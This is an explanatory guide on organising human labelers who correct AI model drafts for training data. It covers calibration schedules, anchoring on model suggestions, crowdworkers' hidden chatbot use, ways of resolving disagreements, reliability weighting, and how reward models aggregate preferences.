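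### A schedule for 20 people

The food project hires 20 labelers for 30 hours a week at $25 an hour. Each draft takes about 15 minutes. Two leads run the work, and a food-safety specialist advises them.

| First week | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | Labelers read the guideline and correct 12 practice drafts, with feedback after each. |
| Tuesday | Everyone corrects the same 24 drafts separately. The leads list the disagreements. |
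| Wednesday | Four groups of five vote secretly on the 15 most disputed drafts, discuss them and vote again. The leads revise the guideline. |
| Thursday | Everyone corrects 24 fresh drafts under the new version. Half of them contain a planted error. |
| Friday | Those who pass start production. The others practise and take another fresh batch on Monday. |

The groups meet separately so that the leads can compare their conclusions. If all four groups decide a case the same way, the rule is probably easy to write. If they split two against two, the case is a policy choice that whoever is responsible for the model should make. The specialist joins each group only after the second vote, to correct any factual errors.

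The training week costs up to $15,000 in wages and produces few usable targets. It also doesn't reliably show who is good at the job. If the pass mark is eight of the 12 planted errors, someone who finds three quarters of errors in the long run has an 84% chance of passing, and someone who finds half has a 19% chance. The leads also look at how many sound drafts each person changed. Admission is provisional, and for the first fortnight the leads review one in ten of each labeler's targets. At six minutes per target, the reviews take the leads about 21 hours a week in total.

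From the second week, each labeler's 30 hours include six hidden gold drafts with known errors, six drafts that a randomly chosen colleague also corrects, and a one-hour meeting about that week's disagreements. Together these take four hours and leave time for 104 other drafts. The leads get 60 comparisons a week from the shared drafts across the team. Two people may agree only because they read the same draft, so the leads give more weight to the gold drafts when they decide whether to pause someone.

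The leads decide whether to pause a labeler based on four weeks of results, or 24 gold drafts. A labeler who normally finds 75% of the errors would find about 18, and the leads pause anyone who finds 13 or fewer. This rule catches 73% of labelers whose rate has fallen to 50% for the whole period, and wrongly pauses about 2% of those who are still at 75%. With 20 labelers, that means a false alarm roughly every nine weeks, so a lead reads some of a paused labeler's recent work before mentioning retraining.

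The labeler will have corrected about 416 ordinary drafts before a pause. If a tenth of them contained an error and the labeler found only half of those errors, about 21 remain. Redoing all the drafts would take 104 hours. The leads can first have a colleague check 40 of them, then redo only the drafts for the kinds of question where errors turn up, unless the errors are spread across all kinds.

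Someone who joins in the third month reads the guideline, does the practice drafts and corrects a fresh batch before attending any meeting. Several experienced labelers correct the same batch. Where the newcomer's corrections differ from all of theirs, the leads ask the experienced labelers which written rule they followed. If nobody can point to one, the team has been using a convention that isn't in the guideline, and the leads decide whether to add it or drop it.

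## Running the joint work so that people still judge the model's draft

A labeler who knows the guideline well and passes every test can still approve a wrong answer because it was already on the screen. This anchoring leads labelers to correct too little, while distrust of the model leads them to correct too much. Two experiments from 2025 measured how crowdworkers handle a model's suggestions, one on a task with right answers and one without.

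### Errors that people catch and errors they miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves so that they could choose where the errors went. Experts had already determined the right answers.

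The researchers varied three things at random. The first three statements were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a statement. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores, and four of those came with a wrong statement.

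Whether the first three statements were all wrong or all right made no measurable difference to how watchful people were afterwards. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, but it was worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. People may also have been trying their best already.

The kind of error mattered far more:

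| What was wrong with the statement | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Digits swapped or invented | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Nothing, but the table was hard to interpret | 21% |

Over two thirds of people accepted a figure that broke the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People can compare digits by glancing at the table, but to apply a rule they have to understand what the figure measures. Labelers on the food project would probably notice a draft that gives 47 degrees where the official page says 74, but they would be less likely to notice one that applies the two-hour rule to a food the rule doesn't cover.

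Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that requiring people to type in a correct value made them reject fewer statements and accept more wrong ones, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But people also rejected fewer right statements, so overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%. That difference is statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappears in a model that also accounts for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. The requirement seems mainly to have replaced one kind of mistake with another.

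Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the bonus or the early errors did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong statements, although they also rejected more right ones. Participants who had not taken the survey, and who resemble the crowdworkers a project would normally get, performed much like the half who favoured AI.

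A team shouldn't rush to hire sceptics on this evidence, because four of the seven scored statements were wrong, and a good model makes far fewer errors than that. Two invented labelers show how much this matters:

| | Wary labeler | Trusting labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 70% | 60% |
| Right drafts rejected | 35% | 28% |
| Correct decisions if 4 drafts in 7 are wrong | 68% | 65% |
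| Correct decisions if 1 draft in 10 is wrong | 66% | 71% |

A labeler who is wary of the model's drafts does better in the experiment but worse when the model is good. For the same reason, requiring people to supply a correction might raise accuracy by more than two points when most drafts are right. It would still let more of the model's errors into the data, and those may be the errors that matter on a question about drug doses.

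Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how well people would have done alone. Perhaps only 31% would have applied the rule correctly without a suggestion.

### Five people and the same suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include a group that worked without a model's help. The study's 410 annotators read quotes from group conversations, mostly about vaccination in New York during the pandemic, and chose which of 20 themes each quote expressed, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

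Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or found them already highlighted in the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
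| GPT-4's F1 score, marked against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions saved no time. The groups who saw them took seconds longer, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Unanimity was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. They apparently read the quotes, found GPT-4's interpretation plausible and went along with it.

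The themes have no official answers, so the low score of 0.47 doesn't prove GPT-4 wrong, and its labels may have been better than the crowd's. But Schroeder and colleagues also ran the experiment with suggestions from Llama, Meta's model, which scored 0.44 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its labels. People's labels moved towards those of whichever model made the suggestions, so the rise in scores is weak evidence of either model's quality.

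The change could alter a study's conclusions. People working alone found 4 quotes out of 200 in which the speaker had based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions as text, they found 19. A health department relying on the second set would think that data persuaded far more people.

### Agreement that comes from the draft

Showing labelers the same suggestions also makes them agree with each other more, which can look like better work. Suppose two labelers working alone agree with each other on 70% of items, and each agrees with the model's draft on 70%. Now both see the draft, and each adopts it without further thought on a random 60% of items.

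Both adopt it on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the items, and there they always agree. On the other 64%, either one person's own view meets the draft or two people's own views meet. Both kinds of comparison produce 70% agreement, so the total is

$$0.36 \times 1 + 0.64 \times 0.70 = 0.808$$

The two labelers' agreement has risen from 70% to about 81%. If the labelers and the draft were each right on 80% of items before, each labeler's accuracy is still 80%. If the draft was right on only 70%, each labeler's accuracy falls to 74%, yet their agreement rises to the same 81%. Each labeler also now agrees with the draft on 88% of items, so the model appears to have improved as well.

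Cohen's kappa doesn't remove the effect, because copying from the same draft isn't agreement by chance. In this example, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.62 if the items are yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers.

Real labelers probably adopt drafts most often when they are unsure, rather than at random. Those are the items on which they would have disagreed, so the real inflation could be larger. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot, who found that people's errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels and more random when they worked alone. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but a model can learn an error that every labeler has copied from the same draft.

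### Help that leaves the verdict to the person

Labelers need not always work alone, because a model's help can make them more thorough. At OpenAI in 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code with and without a critic model. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments without the critic. With it, they started from a form that already held the critic's comments. They kept or deleted these more often than they reworded them or added their own. So the contractors were good at removing false alarms, but they were likely to miss a bug that the critic had overlooked.

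When contractors rechecked ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a mistaken critique sounded convincing. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the corrected data was any better.

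*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of a model's help are useful. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. Another model searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

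The model was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right on 75.1%. But people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the model's work on these uncertain sentences:

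| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 84% to 86% | Lower than without help |

Quoted evidence helped people when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right but misled people when it was wrong, so it brought no overall gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an earlier paper from the same company, warned in 2025 that human raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Showing people two copies of the model arguing for opposite verdicts neither helped nor misled them. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people were given quoted evidence and several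 of them voted on each uncertain sentence.

The benefit disappeared in a later round. People from the same pool had become better at the task, and individuals working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. The quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and a display with the model's verdict and confidence lowered it. A team that introduces an assistant should therefore test it again after a few months, as its labelers may have improved enough not to need it.

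People in both projects judged answers rather than editing them, so applying the results to editing takes some guesswork. On the food project, the software could open the food agency's page next to the draft, at the passage on reheating rice, without stating that the draft is 92% likely to be correct.

### Chatbots that the team did not provide

A team can decide how its own model presents a draft, but labelers may also consult other models without telling anyone. In an early attempt to measure this, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on earlier human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT. The detector classed 15 to 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (33% to 46%) as a model's work, depending on how strict they made it.

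The sample was tiny, and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated model use at about 30%. Asking people not to use models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. But people who were asked not to use models wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

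More recent figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found signs of model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and in over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their countermeasures reduced model use but did not necessarily improve the data.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had better evidence than a detector can give. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with those people's records on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of 712,930 pieces of work over more than three years. Although 68% of the people had used it for Prolific work at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

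The figure could be too low, because about three quarters of the participants also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. A data team has a bigger problem applying it, because most of the tasks were research studies. Participants used AI more often in longer and better-paid tasks, and correcting a model's drafts often takes longer and pays better.

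Sehgal and colleagues also found that rules against using AI had little effect. They identified 60 cases in which people used AI despite instructions that prohibited it, and the researchers who commissioned the work paid for all of them. Over half of the AI-assisted work involved a choice, rating or exact answer, so people may also use AI on a project that only asks them to pick the better of two replies.

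Most ways of spotting labelers who hand their corrections to a chatbot work badly in joint projects. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using models, 64% mentioned a writing style typical of AI, which was the most common sign. But an edited draft sounds like a model anyway, because a model wrote most of it. A labeler who pastes the draft into a second chatbot and asks for corrections would leave few traces in the text.

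Platforms have also started to monitor people's behavior. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that in February 2026 the company launched checks for non-human behavior that cover every question in a study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test in which the company's check flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific, so independent tests would be more convincing. These checks look for programs acting without a person, which is a different problem from a person asking a chatbot about one difficult item.

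Programs answering in place of people may also be a bigger problem on other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect such programs, depending on the platform. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed.

A few labelers account for most of the model use, so a data team will learn more from looking at each labeler's work over several weeks than from examining single items. The team can also make it easier for labelers to admit using a model. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned of model use because workers told them. If labelers could tick a box marked "I used another tool" without losing pay, the team could set those items aside.

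### When the time allowed shrinks

Deadlines give labelers a reason to rely more on the model's draft and on outside chatbots. The retail specialist whom The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed turned to chatbots after her time per task was cut, and the pathologists relied more on the model's figure when they were rushed.

In the experiment on emissions tables, slower participants accepted fewer wrong statements but also rejected more right ones. The effect was weak, and time alone had almost no correlation with accuracy. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and others in which people anchored more on a model's advice when they had less time to decide.

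A shorter limit also reduces checking more than reading or editing. Suppose a labeler on the food project takes three minutes to read the question and the model's draft, eight to look up eight facts and four to edit. If the project manager cuts the limit from 15 minutes to 10, the labeler still needs seven minutes to read and edit, which leaves time to look up only three of the eight facts. The finished reply will look much the same.

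Monitoring can hide this problem, because if managers reward labelers for speed, the person who skips the checks looks the most productive. A better way to set the time limit is to have several experienced people work through 30 or 40 drafts with no limit, check their accuracy, and allow at least as much time as the careful ones took.

### Comparing the remedies

Five measures could help people keep judging the draft. Some reduce anchoring, and others only reveal it.

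| Measure | Evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make accepting and rejecting equally hard | Unequal effort changes decisions, but nobody in these studies tested equal effort | A second labeler, or a source for every accepted draft |
| Track edits and time | Weak, because time hardly predicts accuracy | Little money, some loss of privacy |
| Plant errors in drafts | Good for measuring what people miss, unproven for keeping them alert | Writing and checking each error |
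| Answer before seeing the draft | Earlier studies found less reliance on advice, but not with edited replies | About a minute per draft for a one-sentence answer |
| Have people do a random sample unaided | Good for measuring how far drafts change people's answers | Under 2% of wages in the example below |

Beck and colleagues suggest evening out the effort of accepting and correcting drafts by having one group judge them and another correct those the first group rejects. NVIDIA's experience with HelpSteer3 gives this some support, since its researchers suspected that editors overlooked serious faults to avoid repairing them. The alternative is to make accepting a draft harder, for example by having labelers copy in the line from the official source that supports its main claim, which they should have looked up anyway. Either change could also increase overcorrection, because the extra effort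 of correcting deters people from changing drafts that are right.

Tracking takes little effort because the software already has the information. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a 2026 course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter advise recording the time per item, the pattern of revisions and people's confidence. Time is a poor guide by itself, since participants in the emissions experiment averaged 55 seconds per table whether they judged it correctly or not. Edit rates may be more useful if the software assigns drafts at random. If most labelers change about 25% of drafts and one changes 5% of the 104 ordinary drafts in a week, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. That labeler may be careless, or may be right that most of the others' edits are unnecessary, so a lead has to read some of the drafts.

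Planted errors, which can also serve as an entrance test, show what labelers miss once the work has become routine. The emissions results suggest planting fewer wrong digits and more violations of the guideline, because a labeler who catches 82% of the wrong digits may catch only 31% of the violations. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs that their critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder for people to find as well. Three wrong statements at the start had no effect on how carefully people read the next seven, so a team that wants planted errors to keep people alert probably has to tell them afterwards which ones they missed. The team also has to restore the original text before training on the draft.

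To reduce anchoring, the team can ask labelers for their own answer before showing them the model's draft. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied less on a model's advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. Giving a rating first takes seconds, but writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of having a draft, so labelers could write one sentence instead. For example, a labeler reads the question about soup left out overnight and types "Throw it away, because boiling doesn't destroy the toxins" before the draft appears. The team also gets a record of what the labeler thought beforehand. This won't eliminate anchoring, since the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still gave the model's nearly as much weight.

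The remaining measure is the unaided sample, a random share of items that people do without seeing the draft. The food project's 20 labelers already share enough drafts for the leads to compare two people's work 60 times a week. The software could hide the draft for 30 of these, so that both people write the reply themselves. If each reply takes 25 minutes instead of 15, the 60 unaided replies add ten hours a week, or $250 on a weekly wage bill of $15,000.

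After two weeks the team would have 60 comparisons of each kind, too few to reliably distinguish 81% agreement from 70%. After seven weeks it would have 210 of each, and a gap of that size would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison fails if labelers use their own chatbots to answer the unaided questions, so the leads should first check anyone who pastes in whole paragraphs.

If the aided pairs do agree more, the food-safety specialist can read replies from both groups without knowing which group wrote each one. If the aided replies contain fewer errors, the labelers learned something from the drafts. If they contain just as many, the extra agreement came from copying, and the leads shouldn't count it as a sign of quality.

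## Settling disagreements and keeping a record of them

When only one person works on each item, as is usual with written answers, the data never shows disagreement. The food project's 20 labelers, working alone, complete 2,080 ordinary drafts a week. Half of them might tell a user to refreeze thawed chicken and the other half to cook it first. The data would contain only the assigned labeler's reply, with no sign that a colleague would have written the opposite.

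A check by a second person only partly solves this. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of over 1,000 science olympiad problems with written solutions. A model drafted up to 16 solutions per problem, annotators corrected those that reached the right answer, and at least one other person audited each problem. The team also rechecked a random 5% every week and used what it found to revise the guidelines. Audits like these catch mistakes, but an auditor who reads a sound solution will probably pass it even if they would have written a different one. That matters little for olympiad problems, which have a right answer, but it would hide the dispute about the chicken.

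A team can find such disputes only by giving a random share of items to two people who work separately. The food project already gets 60 such pairs a week. Suppose the leads find different main advice in 24 of the first 240, or 10%. Then about 208 of the 2,080 drafts that one person handles each week would have received different advice from a different labeler. With this sample, the true number could be from about 140 to 300. It could be even higher, because both people in most pairs worked from the same draft, which inflates agreement.

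### Comparing decisions instead of wording

Software can easily count the words two replies share, but that count is a poor measure of agreement. If two people edit the same 80-word draft, their versions will share most of its words even if one person adds a "not" that reverses the advice.

As in the calibration sessions, the leads compare decisions. Here they do so by listing the claims and decisions in each reply. In this case, a user asks, "I thawed raw chicken in the fridge yesterday. Can I freeze it again?" The model's draft answer is yes, with a warning that the texture may suffer.

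| | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Left unchanged | Changed the main advice |
| What to do | Freeze it again raw | Cook it first, then freeze it |
| Source | American official advice | British official advice |
| Texture | Mentioned | Left out |

The leads count this pair as a disagreement because the main advice differs. They report smaller decisions separately, since agreement on ten trivial points could otherwise hide a dispute about safety. Whoever makes the lists shouldn't know who wrote which reply, and a second person should redo some of the lists, because readers can also disagree about which claims a text contains.

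### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had compared the same pairs of model answers. They looked at pairs where annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Researchers then classified samples by hand, with more than one cause allowed per pair. These were the most common causes:

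| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Mistakes contributed to only a minority of the disagreements, and annotators sometimes missed the mistake or weighed it differently. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for each pair (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They also come from comparisons of finished answers. When two people edit the same draft, they start from the same length and format, so style probably causes less of their disagreement and mistakes more.

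A difference in style can be a mistake rather than a matter of taste. For example, a ten-sentence reply is wrong if a prescriptive guideline asks for two sentences.

To find the cause of a disagreement, the leads ask both labelers for their reasons before either sees the other's reply. Then each reads what the other wrote.

| What happens next | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler immediately sees an error | Mistake | Correct the target and tell the labeler |
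| Each cites a rule | Unclear guideline | Choose, rewrite the rule and check earlier targets |
| Both say it depends on the user's situation | Missing information | Ask the user, or cover each case |
| Both understand the other's reasons and still disagree | Values or taste | Have the person responsible for the model's behavior choose, or keep both |

The chicken question doesn't say where the user lives, which affects the answer. Official American advice allows people to refreeze raw chicken that thawed in the fridge, while British advice is to cook it first. The guideline also has a gap, because it calls a claim accurate if any national agency supports it.

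Zhang and colleagues had a model score answers to ambiguous requests out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.94. A team that uses a model as its judge may therefore see scores fall after it teaches its own model to ask.

### Votes, senior decisions and deletion

When several people answer the same item, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Voting works well against mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

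Voting works less well when labelers have different values. Suppose 60% of labelers would give only the official advice, while 40% would add that the risk is small. A random panel of three will side with the larger group only 65% of the time, so similar questions will get different answers depending on who is on the panel. Storing only the winning answer also leaves no record of the disagreement.

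Edited replies cause a further problem, because three people will usually produce three different texts. The team can hold a vote on each decision instead, but the winning decisions may contradict each other. Here three labelers consider a pastry left on a kitchen counter:

| | Is it perishable? | Was it out too long? | Should the user discard it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
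| Second labeler | Yes | No | No |
| Third labeler | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A reply built from the majority answers would say that the pastry is perishable, has been out too long and is fine to eat, a combination none of the three believes. It's safer to vote only on the final advice, then use a whole reply from someone who gave that advice.

Adjudication avoids contradictions of this kind because one more person, usually someone senior, decides. When their two student labelers disagreed on a comment, Alim and colleagues sent it to one of ten senior validators. The students' kappa was 0.73. If they used each of the three labels about as often as it appears in the final data, they disagreed on roughly 17% of comments, so the validators decided about 34,000 of the 200,000 labels.

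The 94.2% match in that project's blind audit covers easy and contested comments together. If the auditors matched 98% of the labels the students had agreed on, they matched only about 76% of the labels a validator had decided. A team that adjudicates should therefore audit the adjudicated items separately. It should also keep the original labels.

Some teams delete contested items. Zhang and colleagues point out that the public version of HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 pairs, left out those with high disagreement. The full set has about 12,000. Deletion does little harm when the dispute is about bullet points. But people will still ask the model about thawed chicken, and if the team deletes that item, the model will answer from whatever it learned earlier.

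### Weighting people by estimated reliability

A plain vote counts a careless labeler as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating patients' true answers from imperfect records, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Data teams now use it to estimate the right label and each person's reliability at the same time. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labeled for boredom and engagement, used this procedure:

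1. Estimate the most likely answer to each item from everyone's labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each person's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, with more weight for people who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The error rates form a table for each person, known as a confusion matrix, which shows how often they give each answer when another is correct. In step 3, the probability that answer *k* is correct is

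$$P(\text{correct answer}=k)\propto \pi_k\prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\ell_m}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose correct answer is *k*, $\ell_m$ is the answer that labeler *m* gave, and $C^{(m)}_{k,\ell_m}$ is how often labeler *m* gives that answer when *k* is correct.

Suppose half of all drafts are wrong, and one labeler judges drafts correctly 90% of the time while two others each do so 60% of the time. If the first labeler calls a draft wrong and the other two call it right, the odds that it is wrong are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the first labeler's judgment outweighs the other two combined.

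The method can also fail badly when its assumptions don't hold. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes people's errors are independent and their behavior stays constant. Labelers who review the same draft break the first assumption. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong, one labeler rejects exactly those 10, and two others approve everything. The majority accepts all 100 drafts. Step 2 then counts ten errors against the careful labeler and none against the other two, so step 3 changes nothing and the procedure stops with the best labeler ranked last.

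A team can reduce this risk by starting from answers it already trusts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the initial error rates when combining labels from two models. The food project's gold items could be used to set initial error rates for decisions such as whether to discard a draft.

### Learning expertise during training

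Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, which most written targets don't have. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each person's reliability while they train the model, and a single label per item is enough. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{labeler } i \text{ answers } y)=\beta_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

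*K* is the number of possible answers, and $\beta_i$ is the labeler's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together. When a labeler's $\beta_i$ approaches 0, the method treats their labels as noise, and the model learns almost nothing from them.

The researchers tested this on existing labels from crowdworkers and trained raters. They combined the people who agreed least and most with the accepted answers to get a wide range of reliability. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model when it could use every label.

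| Method | Personal attacks | Toxicity | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 84.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Dawid and Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 61.5% |
| Accepted answers | 96.3% | 74.4% | 70.2% |

REALM beat the other practical methods wherever raters varied in reliability. It made no real difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality. It scored 92.4% on personal attacks with only one label per comment, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. Choosing people from the two extremes probably made the gains larger than they would be with a typical team. The method requires a fixed list of answers, so it can't yet learn from edited replies.

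It is harder to tell whether $\beta_i$ measures expertise or conformity. In one simulation, three labelers answered the same two-option questions about everyday physics. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so those two agreed on 82% of questions and were usually wrong. The labels alone don't show which side is right. Dawid and Skene's method favored the pair's answers, and the trained model scored 35.1%, compared with 64.8% for REALM.

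REALM's advantage must have come from something other than the labels, most likely what the model knew before this training. Results from a version with one label per question support this. The smallest model, which barely beat guessing even when trained on correct answers, gained about 1 point from REALM, while the largest gained 50. The medium model lost its gain when the expertise estimates adjusted too slowly, because it had already learned the wrong labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains to a greater capacity to use the estimates, which may also be part of the explanation.

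If this reading is right, $\beta_i$ partly measures agreement with the model's existing beliefs. That is a serious problem for joint work, where a good labeler disagrees with the model when it is wrong. A pharmacist who keeps correcting the same model error about a drug could get a low score for doing so. Before a team weights people this way, it should check the estimates against gold items where a document settles the answer and the model's draft is wrong. If people with high scores don't do better on those items, the scores shouldn't affect training.

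### How pooled preferences become a vote

Training a reward model may settle labelers' disagreements by a vote, even if the team never meant to hold one. The standard method gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a labeler is to prefer one answer to the other. It usually pools everyone's choices without recording who made them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooling choices this way ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another.

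Suppose a user wants to use up leftover rice, and the model offers three responses: a short recipe, a recipe with a storage warning, and a warning with no recipe. Sixty percent of labelers rank them in that order. The other 40%, who are more cautious, put the recipe with a warning first, the warning alone second and the short recipe last.

| | Beats short recipe | Beats recipe with warning | Beats warning alone | Average |
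|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Recipe with warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Warning alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The recipe with a warning wins, although 60% of labelers prefer the short recipe to both alternatives. That may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on which replies the model generated. If the model had not generated the reply that contained only a warning, which nobody ranked first, the short recipe would have won by 60% to 40%.

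Labelers can also gain by lying. If the larger group falsely ranks the warning alone above the recipe with a warning, the average for the recipe with a warning falls to 40% and the short recipe wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so a real reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where 80% of users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. If the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 to each of the others, including it would help by 1.2 points per user on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the reward model would score answers higher without it. The paper also proves that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone.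 Asking people how strongly they feel would help, though it would give more influence to anyone with extreme views.

The unrecorded difference can be in the instructions rather than the people. One public dataset from Anthropic combines labelers' comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for the one trained on the combined data. Mixing targets from two versions of a guideline creates the same kind of problem.

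### Keeping the spread of answers

A team can keep the distribution of labels, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for another, instead of choosing a winner. This helps only if training can use the distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on every individual label instead of the majority's, but it didn't distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. On MultiPref, it scored 0.44 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

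They then trained a model to predict both the average score and how much people's scores would vary. It scored 0.62 on the same measure and was slightly better at predicting which answer labelers preferred. A team could use such a model to find contested items in work that only one person has labeled, though 0.62 is too low for it to replace paired labeling.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. When they set one of these models to penalize answers whose spread included low scores, it scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the trick prompts, about half the rate of the standard model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

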